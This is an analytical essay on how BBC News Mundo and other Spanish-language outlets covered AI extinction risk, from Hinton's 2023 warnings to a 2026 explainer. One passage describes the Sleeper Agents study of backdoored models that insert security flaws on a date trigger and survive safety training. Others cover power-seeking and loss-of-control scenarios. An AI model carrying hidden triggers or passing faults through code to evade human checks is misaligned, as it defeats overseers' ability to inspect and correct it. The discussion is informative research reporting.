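# BBC News Mundo's Spanish-language explainers and interviews on AI risk

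## What BBC News Mundo is and how its articles reach Latin American readers

BBC News Mundo (BBC Mundo for short) is the Spanish-language service of the BBC World Service, the international arm of Britain's public broadcaster. It publishes mainly for Latin America but also serves Spanish speakers in the United States. Its coverage of the dangers of artificial intelligence runs from computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in 2023 to a September 2026 estimate, by a researcher at one of the leading AI companies, of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade.

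A few terms recur in that coverage. Superintelligence (*superinteligencia*) is an AI system far better than the best human minds in practically every field. Alignment (*alineación*) is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend and value. Existential risk (*riesgo existencial*) is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A statement in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) shows how these ideas fit together. It comes from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at the AI company OpenAI and had just joined its board. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die.

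### From shortwave radio to TikTok

The service began on 14 March 1938 as the BBC's Latin American Service, with fifteen-minute radio broadcasts in Spanish and Portuguese. The BBC meant to counter the propaganda that Nazi Germany and fascist Italy were already aiming at the region. It also arranged early on for local stations to rebroadcast its programmes, so it has reached Latin Americans through other outlets almost from the start.

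During the Falklands War of 1982, the service reported Argentine claims without comment, which annoyed the British government. The Argentine government jammed the signal and forbade the country's radio stations to contact the service for interviews. The service launched a website in 1999, at first a single page for debating one subject a week, and took the name BBC Mundo in 2005. *The BBC World Service's savings programmes* (2025), a report by Britain's public-spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, dates the closure of Mundo's radio service to 2008, though other histories put the last broadcasts in 2011. The report classes Mundo as now digital-only.

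The World Service's language sites carry articles, video and audio. Its teams also post to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, and the mix of platforms varies by language.

British households pay for most of the BBC World Service through the television licence fee, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (the foreign ministry) pays for the rest. The National Audit Office lists £221 million from the licence fee and £137 million from the ministry for 2025-26, which makes the ministry's share 38%. Reuters put that share at about 30% when it reported a new funding deal in March 2026, and the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline put it at about a third. The Reuters figure seems to reflect the previous year's split, since the auditors' inflation-adjusted numbers for 2024-25 work out at 28%. The ministry's grant then rose sharply and the licence fee's contribution fell. The new deal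 adds £11 million a year for three years.

The foreign ministry's funding of the BBC World Service gives it some power over the service. According to the National Audit Office, the BBC has to agree objectives and targets with the ministry for audience reach, quality, impact and value, and it cannot close a whole language service without the Foreign Secretary's agreement. These powers affect the shape of the service but fall far short of a say over individual stories. Audiences seem to agree. In the BBC's own global survey for 2024-25, the World Service again came first among international news providers for reliability, trustworthiness and independence, although its scores were five or six percentage points lower than three years earlier.

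Mundo reached 8.8 million people in an average week in 2024-25, by the auditors' count. AIB's *BBC achieves record-breaking global audience of more than half a billion* (2026), a BBC announcement on the site of the Association for International Broadcasting, gives the BBC's newest figures. It puts the World Service at 355 million people a week, up 14% in a year, and reports 40% growth for Mundo, mainly from TikTok and Instagram, but gives no absolute number for Mundo. Applying that growth to the auditors' 8.8 million gives about 12.3 million, a rough guess because the two sets of figures may not rest on quite the same basis. Much of the new audience came through social video rather than the long written explainers in which BBC Mundo sets out the case about AI.

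### Original reporting and adaptation

BBC Mundo produces articles in two ways. In original reporting, a Mundo journalist finds the sources, does the interviews and writes in Spanish. In an adaptation, the journalist translates something the BBC has already published in English, and often cuts, reorders or adds context for readers in the region. The economics favour a good deal of adaptation, since neither Mundo nor the Portuguese-language BBC News Brasil has a large newsroom for the continent it covers. In July 2025 the World Service had 64 staff in the Americas, the region that includes both services, though some people who work for them may be based elsewhere, including London.

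The explainer that BBC Mundo's partners began to run on 14 September 2026 is almost certainly an adaptation. (An explainer answers basic questions about a subject instead of reporting one event.) Its headline translates as "Why there are concerns that AI could threaten humanity and how real they are". The copy on the site of the Costa Rican broadcaster Teletica, BBC News Mundo's *Por qué hay preocupaciones de que la IA pueda amenazar a la humanidad* (2026), is credited only to the service. The next morning, the Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense ran a BBC News Brasil article that covers the same material in the same order, *Por que há o temor sobre IA acabar com a humanidade* (McMahon, 2026), and credited it to Liv McMahon, a BBC technology reporter. A second Brazilian newspaper, Estado de Minas, also credited McMahon.

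Both language versions also use a photograph of a protest in London, and the image file has the same BBC identifier in each. The lead image on the site of the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre has the same identifier as the one in the Brazilian papers. Two newsrooms working independently would be unlikely to choose the same people, sequence and files, and a common English text by McMahon explains all these matches.

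Adaptation leaves room for editing, though, and the two versions differ slightly in tone. Both report the suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI companies, want regulation because it would entrench their lead. The Brazilian text attributes this simply to "some critics", while BBC News Mundo says they suggest it "perhaps with a certain cynicism", which tilts the reader against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in the Portuguese version that AI has advanced "drastically" faster than expected, but only "much" faster in the Spanish.

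The Spanish text quotes one forecast in two different wordings. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher behind the 10% figure, first says that AI may "kill all humans" and, a few paragraphs later, that it may "finish off all humans". The meaning is the same, but the translator chooses the wording of quotations in an adaptation, so anyone who needs a speaker's exact words has to check the English original.

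A named BBC Mundo reporter is a fair sign of original work, as is an interviewee who spoke to "BBC Mundo" or a scene in a Latin American city. A byline that names only the service doesn't show whether the work is original. In the September explainer, the attribution is a better clue. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, spoke "to the BBC", and the picture credit in McMahon names the programme, *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, a British politics show. A note at the foot of the page, where there is one, is better evidence than any of these signs.

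The categories also overlap in practice, since an adaptation can contain a good deal of new work and an original report can include a paragraph from London. Coxon's name in the Spanish text links to another BBC Mundo article, also in Spanish, about the interview, which took place in English.

### The route of one article

The September explainer appeared on partner sites, which republish BBC Mundo's articles under the BBC Mundo byline. BBC Mundo has had such partners since at least the 2010s, when they included El Comercio in Peru, La Nación in Argentina, Semana in Colombia, Ecuavisa in Ecuador and El Mostrador in Chile, along with the MSN and Terra web portals.

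Prensa Libre's copy has a publication time of 18:18:03 Universal Time on 14 September, and Teletica's has 18:18:00, which was 12:18 p.m. in both Guatemala and Costa Rica. Teletica's time looks rounded to the minute, so the gap may have been more than three seconds, but it was almost certainly under a minute. Because both copies also have the same headline and summary, an automatic feed is the likely cause. Prensa Libre also filed the BBC News Mundo piece under "feed de agencias", its label for agency copy, so the article reached the paper much as a wire story from AFP or EFE would.

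Prensa Libre's site has a BBC News Mundo subsection under nine headings, including sport, economy, technology and Guatemala. Teletica gives BBC News Mundo its own section and author page. It also added search keywords, starting with its own name and "noticias costa rica", to the explainer, a story from London about companies in San Francisco.

MDZ, an Argentine news site, followed at 21:45 local time, about six and a half hours after the first two. It kept the headline, the summary and the byline BBC Mundo, and its opening paragraphs match Teletica's word for word, apart from dashes that became hyphens. MDZ almost certainly took the article from BBC Mundo's site, because the file names of its pictures contain the article's address there, run together without punctuation. But it grouped the photographs at the top, so pictures of Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Donald Trump,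 along with a caption about China, appeared before the first line of the article.

*Por qué preocupa que la IA pueda amenazar a la humanidad* (2026) appeared in Chile's El Mostrador on 15 September. Its headline closely follows BBC Mundo's, but where BBC Mundo's has "how real they are", referring to the concerns, El Mostrador's has "how real that fear is". The page's metadata names El Mostrador as the author. El Mostrador has been a BBC Mundo partner, so the natural guess is that the article is a re-edited copy, but El Mostrador's staff could also have written it after reading the BBC's. It is not a confirmed copy, because the headline, summary and credit don't establish whether the text is BBC Mundo's.

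BBC Mundo's summary describes growing calls for regulation as worried researchers and executives issue disturbing warnings. El Mostrador's new summary instead describes a reopened debate, with technology companies and governments disagreeing over how to respond. Many people read only the summary, and El Mostrador's presents the issue as a dispute rather than an alarm.

Other outlets also borrow parts of BBC Mundo's articles, which a count of republished articles would miss. OnCubaNews' *El día que las máquinas nos superen en inteligencia*, written when GPT-4 was the newest model behind ChatGPT, divides opinion on superintelligence into people who expect it to benefit humanity and people who see a threat, and credits BBC Mundo for this division.

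### Who gets counted

All this makes the influence of a BBC Mundo article hard to measure. Visits to the BBC's own site are a poor guide, because someone in San José can read the whole explainer on Teletica without loading a BBC page. The links in Teletica's copy carry a tracking code that identifies Teletica as the partner and Mundo as the service, which lets the BBC see who clicks through. The code doesn't track readers who finish the article without clicking a link.

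Search engines may widen the gap. A web page's hidden code can specify which address search engines should treat as the main version of a text. The Brazilian papers Correio Braziliense and Estado de Minas specify the BBC's page, while Prensa Libre, Teletica and MDZ specify their own. Search engines treat this only as a hint, but it gives someone who searches Google for the Spanish headline a better chance of landing on a national outlet than the Brazilian arrangement would.

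The BBC counts these readers in aggregate. In 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office, 29 million people a week used the World Service's websites directly and 7 million reached its material through other organisations' websites. About one in five of the web audience therefore came through a partner, and the BBC includes them in its total reach. These figures combine all languages, so Mundo's own share could be well above or below a fifth. Weekly reach also counts people, not articles, so it doesn't show how many people read about AI and extinction on 14 September, or how many of those who saw the article under their usual newspaper's masthead noticed that it came from the BBC.

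## How Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warnings were reported

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton announced he was leaving Google. Hinton, then 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the learning programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He told the newspaper he now regretted the work. The same day, Fortune put the danger of "bad actors" in the headline of its report, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google and says he regrets his* (Prakash, 2023). Hinton also spoke to the BBC.

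The resignation came between two public appeals. In March, more than a thousand entrepreneurs and researchers, including Elon Musk and Bengio, had called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton did not sign that appeal, but on 30 May he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Mexican outlet Plaza de Armas reported this as a risk "comparable" to pandemics or nuclear war, which goes a little further than the statement, since risks can deserve priority without being equally large.

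Hinton's two decisions can be reconciled. He told the BBC that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff", and that an American pause would just give China a big lead. The May statement didn't call for a halt. His temperament may also have mattered. According to a profile in the Argentine business daily El Cronista, Hinton objected to Google's work with the US military in 2018, but instead of joining the more than 4,000 colleagues who signed an open letter, he raised his objection privately with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin.

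Spanish readers could easily have got a different idea of Hinton's position. The news site ALnavío reported that he wanted to put the brakes on work in the field until people understood whether they could control AI, and linked this to the calls for a pause. The German broadcaster DW's English summary, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), reported a narrower view, that scientists should make sure they are in control before they expand AI further. Someone can object to bigger systems and still want research to continue, but ALnavío's wording blurs this distinction.

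### The argument about copies

The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* includes an argument for why machines might overtake people. An AI model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can copy those numbers exactly and run the same model on many computers, which nobody can do with a brain. Each copy can learn from different material, and the copies can then pool the changes to their weights so that each gains what the others learned. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all automatically know something as soon as one of them learns it.

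Suppose 10,000 copies each learn ten facts a day, with no overlap. After they pool one day's facts, every copy has 100,000, while a person learning at the same rate has ten. Teaching that person the other 99,990 facts at six minutes each would take 9,999 hours, or about a thousand ten-hour days.

In real training, copies often train on overlapping material, and combining changes to weights is more complicated than adding entries to a list. The chatbots of 2023 also pooled what they learned during training, so telling one of them something in conversation did not instantly inform all the others, although a reader might have supposed that it did from the BBC quotation.

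Still, the argument is a good reason to expect digital systems to accumulate knowledge faster than people. It fits Hinton's view that GPT-4 far exceeded any person in general knowledge but was still worse at reasoning. It is not a reason to expect hostile aims or a loss of control, because a completely obedient system could learn in the same way.

Hinton's argument about loss of control needed a further premise, which he gave when the BBC asked about "bad actors". He imagined someone like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, or intermediate aims, and the robots then deciding "I need to get more power". The usual reason for expecting this is that power helps with almost any goal, though the BBC's article doesn't say so. Hinton called this a nightmare scenario, and it starts with a human decision. The BBC printed his point about copies straight after the robot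 scenario, which makes it easy to mistake that point for evidence that the scenario would happen.

### Which danger came first

In a later article, El Cronista reported that Hinton divided the risks into misuse of AI by people and the autonomy of superintelligent systems. The first group includes convincing fakes and election manipulation. Machines that pursue their own aims fall into the second, and would be so hard to stop because they would be more intelligent than humans. Job losses, which Hinton also raised in 2023, fit neither group very well, since a company that replaces its translators with software is using the software as intended.

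Latin American outlets opened with different parts of Hinton's warnings. In Ecuador, the summary of Primicias' *Por qué renunció el 'padrino' de la inteligencia artificial de Google* named convincing false images and text as Hinton's concern. El Cronista opened with misuse, then listed false content, job losses and killer robots before asking whether machines could become more intelligent than people. The Argentine daily La Voz, using an Associated Press report, turned almost immediately to Hinton's change of mind about machine intelligence. OnCuba News also discussed intelligence before misuse.

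The BBC's English article also covered AI's intelligence first and its misuse second. It left out false content and job losses, the two dangers that readers in 2023 were most likely to face soon.

### How Spain's newspapers reworked the story

González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Intereses editoriales en el debate sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, published in the journal *Estudios sobre el Mensaje Periodístico*, compared the New York Times article on Hinton's resignation with the first report that each of ten dailies in Spain based on it. The sample does not include BBC Mundo or the Latin American press. Five of the dailies began in print (ABC, El Mundo, El País, La Razón and La Vanguardia) and five began online (El Confidencial, El Español, HuffPost, InfoLibre and Público). The researchers looked for five kinds of change: prominence, omission, addition, judgement and distortion.

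The researchers' main example of prominence is the word *padrino* (godfather), which eight of the ten headlines used. The New York Times' Spanish headline had "one of the pioneers", and the researchers read the switch to *padrino* as a way to add drama, with an echo of the Coppola film. But most of the newspapers were probably just translating the Times' English headline, which already had "The Godfather of A.I." on 1 May. The Spanish edition's article came out on 3 May, after eight of the ten newspapers had published.

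There is a stronger case that newspapers distorted Hinton's warning about false material. He had predicted that it would fill the internet and that the average person would no longer be able to know what was true. La Vanguardia's headline quoted this as "Ya no sabemos qué es verdad" (We no longer know what is true), which changed a prediction about ordinary people into a statement about the present that appears to include Hinton. La Razón kept the future tense but left out the reference to the average person.

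La Vanguardia, El País and El Confidencial improved the story by including Hinton's correction on Twitter, where he explained that he had left so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, not to criticise the company. Papers added judgements less often, and only the online ones did so. Público, for instance, described Hinton as looking at his creation almost as if it were a monster.

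To measure omission, the researchers picked out six concerns in the original article and counted how many papers repeated each one.

| Hinton's concern | Legacy papers (of 5) | Online papers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| False content fills the internet | 4 | 2 |
| Harm to the job market | 4 | 2 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2 | 2 |
| Machines soon more intelligent than people | 5 | 4 |
| Unstoppable race between technology companies | 2 | 1 |
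| Future versions threaten humanity | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12** |

Only two papers reported the threat to humanity. El Mundo did not, although its headline warned of "risks for humanity". Its article included only one of the six concerns, the one about machine intelligence.

González-Arias and López-García conclude that legacy newspapers took part more fully than online ones in Hinton's effort to warn the public. Of the passages the researchers classified, 22 of 89 in the legacy newspapers were about Hinton's career, compared with 2 of 64 in the online ones. All six passages written mainly to grab attention were in online newspapers.

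The gap in concerns, however, depends on two unusual items. Público's item was a short agency video with a transcript and contained none of the six concerns. HuffPost's was part of a longer article about Stephen Hawking and contained one. The other three online papers averaged 3.7 concerns each, and the legacy papers 3.6. The format of these two items explains the gap at least as well as editorial interest does. The researchers also call the changes deliberate tools, though they allow that some distortions may be honest mistakes. Comparing texts can't show which changes were deliberate.

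### The BBC interview in Spanish

The BBC's English article clearly contains only one of the study's six concerns, greater-than-human intelligence, though its mention of power-seeking robots comes close to another, the threat to humanity. It would rank near the bottom of the Spanish scale, even though it gives readers more of Hinton's reasoning than a list of worries could. Articles score higher on that scale for covering more of the New York Times' points, but get no credit for explaining them.

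The BBC also didn't mention that LeCun, whom it named as a co-winner of the Turing Award, was much less worried than Hinton. OnCuba News, drawing on the Associated Press, reported LeCun's more optimistic view and included a critic who wanted more attention on the unequal harm AI was already doing.

The BBC ended the article with its own judgement, comparing AI to a speeding train that might one day start building its own tracks. Just before that, it announced "the rise of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The term normally means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but the BBC applied it to software that could do several things "within a remit". According to OnCuba News's summary, BBC Mundo's three-stage explainer was more careful and placed the AI of the time in the first, narrow stage.

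Two of the Latin American articles show how the interview's details could change in Spanish. Neither is a BBC Mundo text, but any BBC Mundo adaptation has to translate the same sentences. El Cronista changed Hinton's 10,000 people to 100,000, which doesn't affect his argument. It also dropped the word "weights" from the quotation, which then mentioned copies of "the same set" without saying what the set contained. Hinton's opposition to stopping development was also left out.

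Hinton told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but added, "I think they soon may be." OnCuba News translated this as "pronto lo serán" ("they soon will be"), which turned a possibility into a prediction. It also described the dangers he had called "quite scary" as "bastante aterradores", which is closer to "rather terrifying".

### One per cent, or ten to twenty

Hinton's warnings spread further after he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es judged that social media posts about his remarks on receiving the prize needed context. Hinton had said that nobody knows whether people could keep control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and had called for research on this.

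On 21 October 2026 El País published an interview from Tenerife that seemed much calmer. In the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), Hinton denies being a "doomer" and puts the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. The opening paragraphs nevertheless describe him as a prophet of catastrophe who partly regrets his life's work, and add that many people have followed his lead since 2023 (Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic fits the pattern).

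A week later, Vazquez (2026), in *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología*, relayed an interview with The Guardian and gave Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% probability that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades. That is ten to twenty times the El País figure. The El País headline sets no time limit, so the two may not refer to quite the same thing, but a longer period should make the El País figure higher.

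Hinton told The Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives a figure to show that the risk is serious even though "we don't know how serious". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI developers use, called such predictions unscientific and harmful. Huang is right that no past cases support them, and El Cronista reported that Hinton himself described his estimate as a personal judgement. But a lack of past cases only makes the risk uncertain; it doesn't show that the risk is small. Hinton replied that there is no second chance if AI takes control. That is also true if the risk is 1%, which for a world of about eight billion people means an expected toll of 80 million lives.

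The 1% headline is therefore weak evidence that Hinton has become less worried. Radio Latina 107.1, a Spanish-language station in the United States, republished only the headline and first paragraph on its website, with a link to El País (*Geoffrey Hinton, el padrino de la IA*, 2026). Another headline a month later suggested the opposite of the 1% headline. Jorge (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel y "padre" de la IA*, quoted Hinton as saying that if human history were a day, we would probably be in its last second.

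Headline quotations were no more reliable in 2026 than in 2023. The headline of Vazquez's article quotes Hinton as saying that we are creating "extraterrestrial beings", but the text of the article says "beings of a different kind". Only the headline's wording sounds like science fiction, though both phrases may come from the English word "alien".

Hinton's views on policy have shifted more clearly than his probability estimates. In 2023 he told the BBC that he was an expert on the science, not on policy, and that governments were responsible for making sure AI did not go rogue. By September 2026 he was demanding urgent state intervention and global laws, according to Perfil's *Geoffrey Hinton, el "padrino de la IA", advirtió que los sistemas superinteligentes* (2026). In the Guardian interview he compared self-regulation by the AI industry to letting tobacco companies design the health warnings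 on their packets.

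## The explainers: what superintelligence is and how real the threat is

Hinton warned in 2023 that machines might soon be more intelligent than people. Later that spring, BBC Mundo tried to explain what that would mean in an article that divided AI into three stages and looked at why many people fear the last one. In its September 2026 explainer, it addressed the harder question of how real the danger is.

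### Three stages

The lowest stage in the 2023 article is artificial narrow intelligence (ANI). As OnCubaNews summarised it, a narrow system handles a single task and does repetitive work within limits its creators set in advance. BBC Mundo's examples were phone maps, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and Google's search engine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes next, and the last stage is superintelligence (ASI), for which BBC Mundo used a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. El Cronista's *Las etapas de la inteligencia artificial*, which retells the same three stages without naming BBC Mundo, gives a fuller version of the definition, in which the machine also surpasses people in scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

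BBC Mundo placed all the AI of 2023 in the narrow stage, "even the most advanced and complex".

The scheme was not new. The Peruvian site Lampadia had already published *La revolución de la IA*, dated January 2015, a Spanish translation of an essay by the American blogger Tim Urban. Lampadia's summary of the essay contains the same three categories and credits them to "scientists", which overstates scientists' role. The individual terms come from researchers, but writers like Urban did much to popularize the three-step scale.

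BBC Mundo quoted Ignacio Gutiérrez, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning on the issue and had organised the open letter asking for a six-month pause. He said people need years to become lawyers, doctors or engineers, while a superintelligence could do it "immediately". That is roughly right for copies of a trained model, as in Hinton's argument, but training the original still takes months.

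Gutiérrez's worst case was an entity that had learned so much about everyone's habits, partly from their internet searches, that it could steer people without their noticing. He did not picture a war between humans and robots. His scenario is more sober than most pictures of superintelligence, but it doesn't require superintelligence or explain why anyone would die. A system that was brilliant at persuasion but mediocre in other fields, such as chemistry, could steer people the same way, and advertisers already build profiles from what people search for.

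BBC Mundo chose two celebrities to represent opposing views of superintelligence. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and AI researcher at Google, expected nanobots (microscopic robots) to bring immortality by 2030. The article said the physicist Stephen Hawking had foreseen "the end of the human race", but he told the BBC in 2014 that AI *could* end it. The pairing leaves out people who expect large benefits and also fear a disaster. One example is Sam Altman, who told the US Congress, according to the same article, that regulating his own industry was "crucial".

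El Cronista's retelling introduced some mistakes. It reported that hundreds of technology companies had asked for a halt to training, but the letter came from individuals and was addressed to the companies. It also claimed that narrow systems cannot make decisions autonomously because they have no self-awareness, though a spam filter has none and still decides which messages to block.

### Where the stages break down

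BBC Mundo's definition of narrow AI suits a satnav but doesn't fit ChatGPT well. In 2023, GPT-4 could draft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a joke without OpenAI having specified each task in advance. GPT-4 could reasonably be described as not yet AGI, but that didn't make it narrow. BBC Mundo's scheme puts it in that category only because there is no stage between narrow AI and AGI.

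Some researchers already disagreed with the placement. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. Microsoft had an interest in the claim as OpenAI's biggest backer, but the matter was still less settled than BBC Mundo's "all" suggested.

The best defence of the narrow label is in *Superintelligence*, an article from ICAEW, a British accountants' institute. ICAEW says chatbots are still narrow because they lack understanding and have one main task, generating content from statistical patterns. But "generating content" covers legal advice, software and poetry, so a system can have that one task and still be broadly capable. Understanding concerns what goes on inside a system, and someone worried about the consequences of AI has more reason to care about what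 the system can do.

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a better classification a few months after BBC Mundo's article. It rated how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers. It classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only at the lowest level, "emerging". This avoids ranking systems on a single scale, since a system can be far ahead of people in one respect and behind in another.

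By late 2026, BBC Mundo's 2023 classification of AI no longer held. The strongest models were proving theorems, writing most of the leading companies' code and often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether that makes them AGI depends on how strictly one interprets the "full range" of human abilities, but this was not repetitive work within preset limits. Forecast timelines had also shortened. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone within the decade, for example, implies at least as high a chance that AI will be *able* to do so.

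### Would superintelligence follow quickly?

El Cronista traced computer scientists' concern to a theory that superintelligence will arrive soon after AGI. The theory predates the three stages, as the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

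How fast AI would improve itself depends on whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's research ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, five doublings take just under two years, which looks like an explosion. If each takes one and a half times as long, the same five take more than 13 years, which does not, even though AI is still improving AI.

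AI can also speed up its own development only to a limited extent. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, progress would be five times faster. If AI did 99%, it would be a hundred times faster. The tasks that remain slow, such as building chip factories and waiting for long experiments, therefore affect the pace of progress more than the ones AI has already taken over.

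Real systems, however, have uneven abilities. An AI system becomes fully general only when its weakest important skill reaches human level, and by then many of its other skills are likely to be far above that level. The first AGI could therefore be superintelligent in several fields from the start, and the gap between the two stages in BBC Mundo's scheme might be short or hardly exist. So "quickly" is plausible, but it is a forecast and not part of how the stages are defined.

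AI could also be dangerous before it reaches the last stage, superintelligence. A system that was better than people only at breaking into computers could do enormous damage, even though it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition, which also requires surpassing people in wisdom and social skills.

### More than 10%

The September 2026 explainer starts directly with people who are worried now. The most striking is Hubinger, with his figure of more than 10% within a decade. He leads work at Anthropic that tests whether alignment methods work.

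BBC Mundo set this beside the view that present systems pose a low risk. Both can be true, just as a doctor can find a patient healthy today and still see a serious risk over the next ten years. Today's low risk is some reassurance about future systems if present ones are safe because they aren't disposed to cause harm, but not if they simply can't cause a catastrophe yet, since that could change as they improve.

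Like Hinton's figures, Hubinger's is a personal judgement, not a measured frequency. He reached it by weighing arguments and the behaviour of current models. A weather service's 10% chance of rain can be checked by seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of the days with that forecast, but Hubinger's figure has no such record behind it.

Even waiting ten years would hardly test these estimates of extinction risk. Nobody could check them if everyone died, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower ones. If one expert puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another at 1%, they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance, so survival would favour the second expert by a factor of only 1.1.

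"More than 10%" is also only a minimum, so 11% and 60% would both fit. Spread evenly over a decade, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, though Hubinger's reasoning suggests the risk would grow as the systems do. The estimate covers only everyone dying, not a permanent loss of control that people survive.

Hubinger does have relevant evidence from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which he and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, which is a good reason to doubt that developers could remove a dangerous aim once a model had one. But the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often such aims would arise on their own, which anyone estimating the probability of extinction would also need to know.

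Hubinger is not an outlier either. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those answers had no ten-year limit, as Hubinger's did, so his estimate is more alarming than the same number from the survey would be. The survey records opinions, which can be wrong even when thousands of people share them.

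BBC Mundo named Hubinger and his employer, so careful readers could see that the figure was his and not an official statistic. But it didn't explain what kind of number it was. A sentence comparing it with a weather forecast would have helped most readers more than restating the prediction.

### Turing's warning, and AI that builds AI

The explainer cites Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons included that machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, which is similar to Hinton's argument about copies.

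Turing had no AI company to promote, so the idea that AI could be dangerous can't have begun as marketing. But his warning is weak evidence that the danger is near. He was reasoning about machines that did not exist, and he expected machines to imitate human conversation well by about 2000, which was too early.

A stronger reason for concern today is that AI helps build its successors. Models write engineers' training code, run experiments and grade newer models' answers. If a better model does these jobs better, the next one arrives sooner. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), experts also discuss the risks of AI "teaching itself to become smarter".

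That phrase suggests a machine quietly rewriting itself, but the process in the companies is more like a research department handing more and more of its work to software. The difference matters for safety because staff can inspect, delay or reject a new model as long as they still understand how it was made. Every task they hand over makes this harder, and a model with a hidden fault could pass it on through the code it writes or the answers it approves. AI-led research could therefore shorten the time available to solve alignment and also make human checks less effective.

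### The doubters

BBC Mundo also included critics with very different objections. Some think machines will never match people, and others think the companies exaggerate.

The claim that machines will never match people in everything is hard to defend. It requires some ability that brains have and no machine could reproduce, and the list of candidates has been shrinking for decades. Even if true, the claim would be less reassuring than it sounds, because a system could be better than people at deception or at designing viruses without matching them in everything else. Computers beat people at chess long before they could hold a conversation. A much better objection to Hubinger would be that machines won't match people within ten years, because his estimate depends on the date.

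The charge of exaggeration is about the people giving the warning. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, a point also disputed throughout BBC Mundo's interviews. But a self-serving claim can still be true, and the charge doesn't apply to Turing or to academics with no financial stake in the industry.

Three prominent Spanish AI experts made a sharper version of the criticism in Agencia SINC's *Distracción, 'marketing' y cero responsabilidades*. They see talk of extinction and superintelligence as a smokescreen for immediate problems. They want people to call recent hacks by language models "cybercrimes", and want the law to hold the developers directly responsible. Their case for accountability is strong whatever the chance of extinction. But the hacks don't fit the smokescreen argument well, because they are both an immediate problem and a small example of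 what people worried about extinction expect to get worse.

### How real is it?

The explainer answers the first half of its headline well. Readers learn who is worried, that the worry is older than the AI industry, and that AI's role in building AI has made it more urgent. BBC Mundo mostly addressed how real the concerns are by setting one opinion next to another. That is fair to the people quoted, but it gives readers little basis for choosing between an Anthropic researcher and his critics.

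For AI to kill everyone within a decade, somebody has to build a system capable of it, the system has to end up with aims that conflict with human survival, people have to fail to notice or stop it, and it has to succeed completely. If someone gave these steps illustrative chances of 50%, 50%, 60% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, the combined chance would be 10.5%, close to Hubinger's floor. Someone who thinks alignment is going well might cut the second figure to 5%, which would lower the total to about 1%.

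The method leaves out other routes, such as a person deliberately using AI to make a weapon. But it shows readers where the disagreement is, and why "today's systems are low risk" and "machines will never match people" answer different parts of the question.

A day after BBC Mundo's explainer, the US public broadcaster NPR ran *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026). Its summary includes the question of whether AI could wipe out humanity, "and if so, how?" That is a better question than "how real?" because a reporter can check a proposed mechanism step by step, unlike a general sense of alarm.

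### EFE asks four scientists

The Spanish news agency EFE built its story around researchers rather than AI companies. In *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"*, Mayo (2026) asked four scientists why AI is supposedly getting out of hand, whose hands those are, whether there is a real risk of extinction and what could be done about it. The order is sensible because the claim that AI is getting "out of hand" needs explaining before anyone judges the risk.

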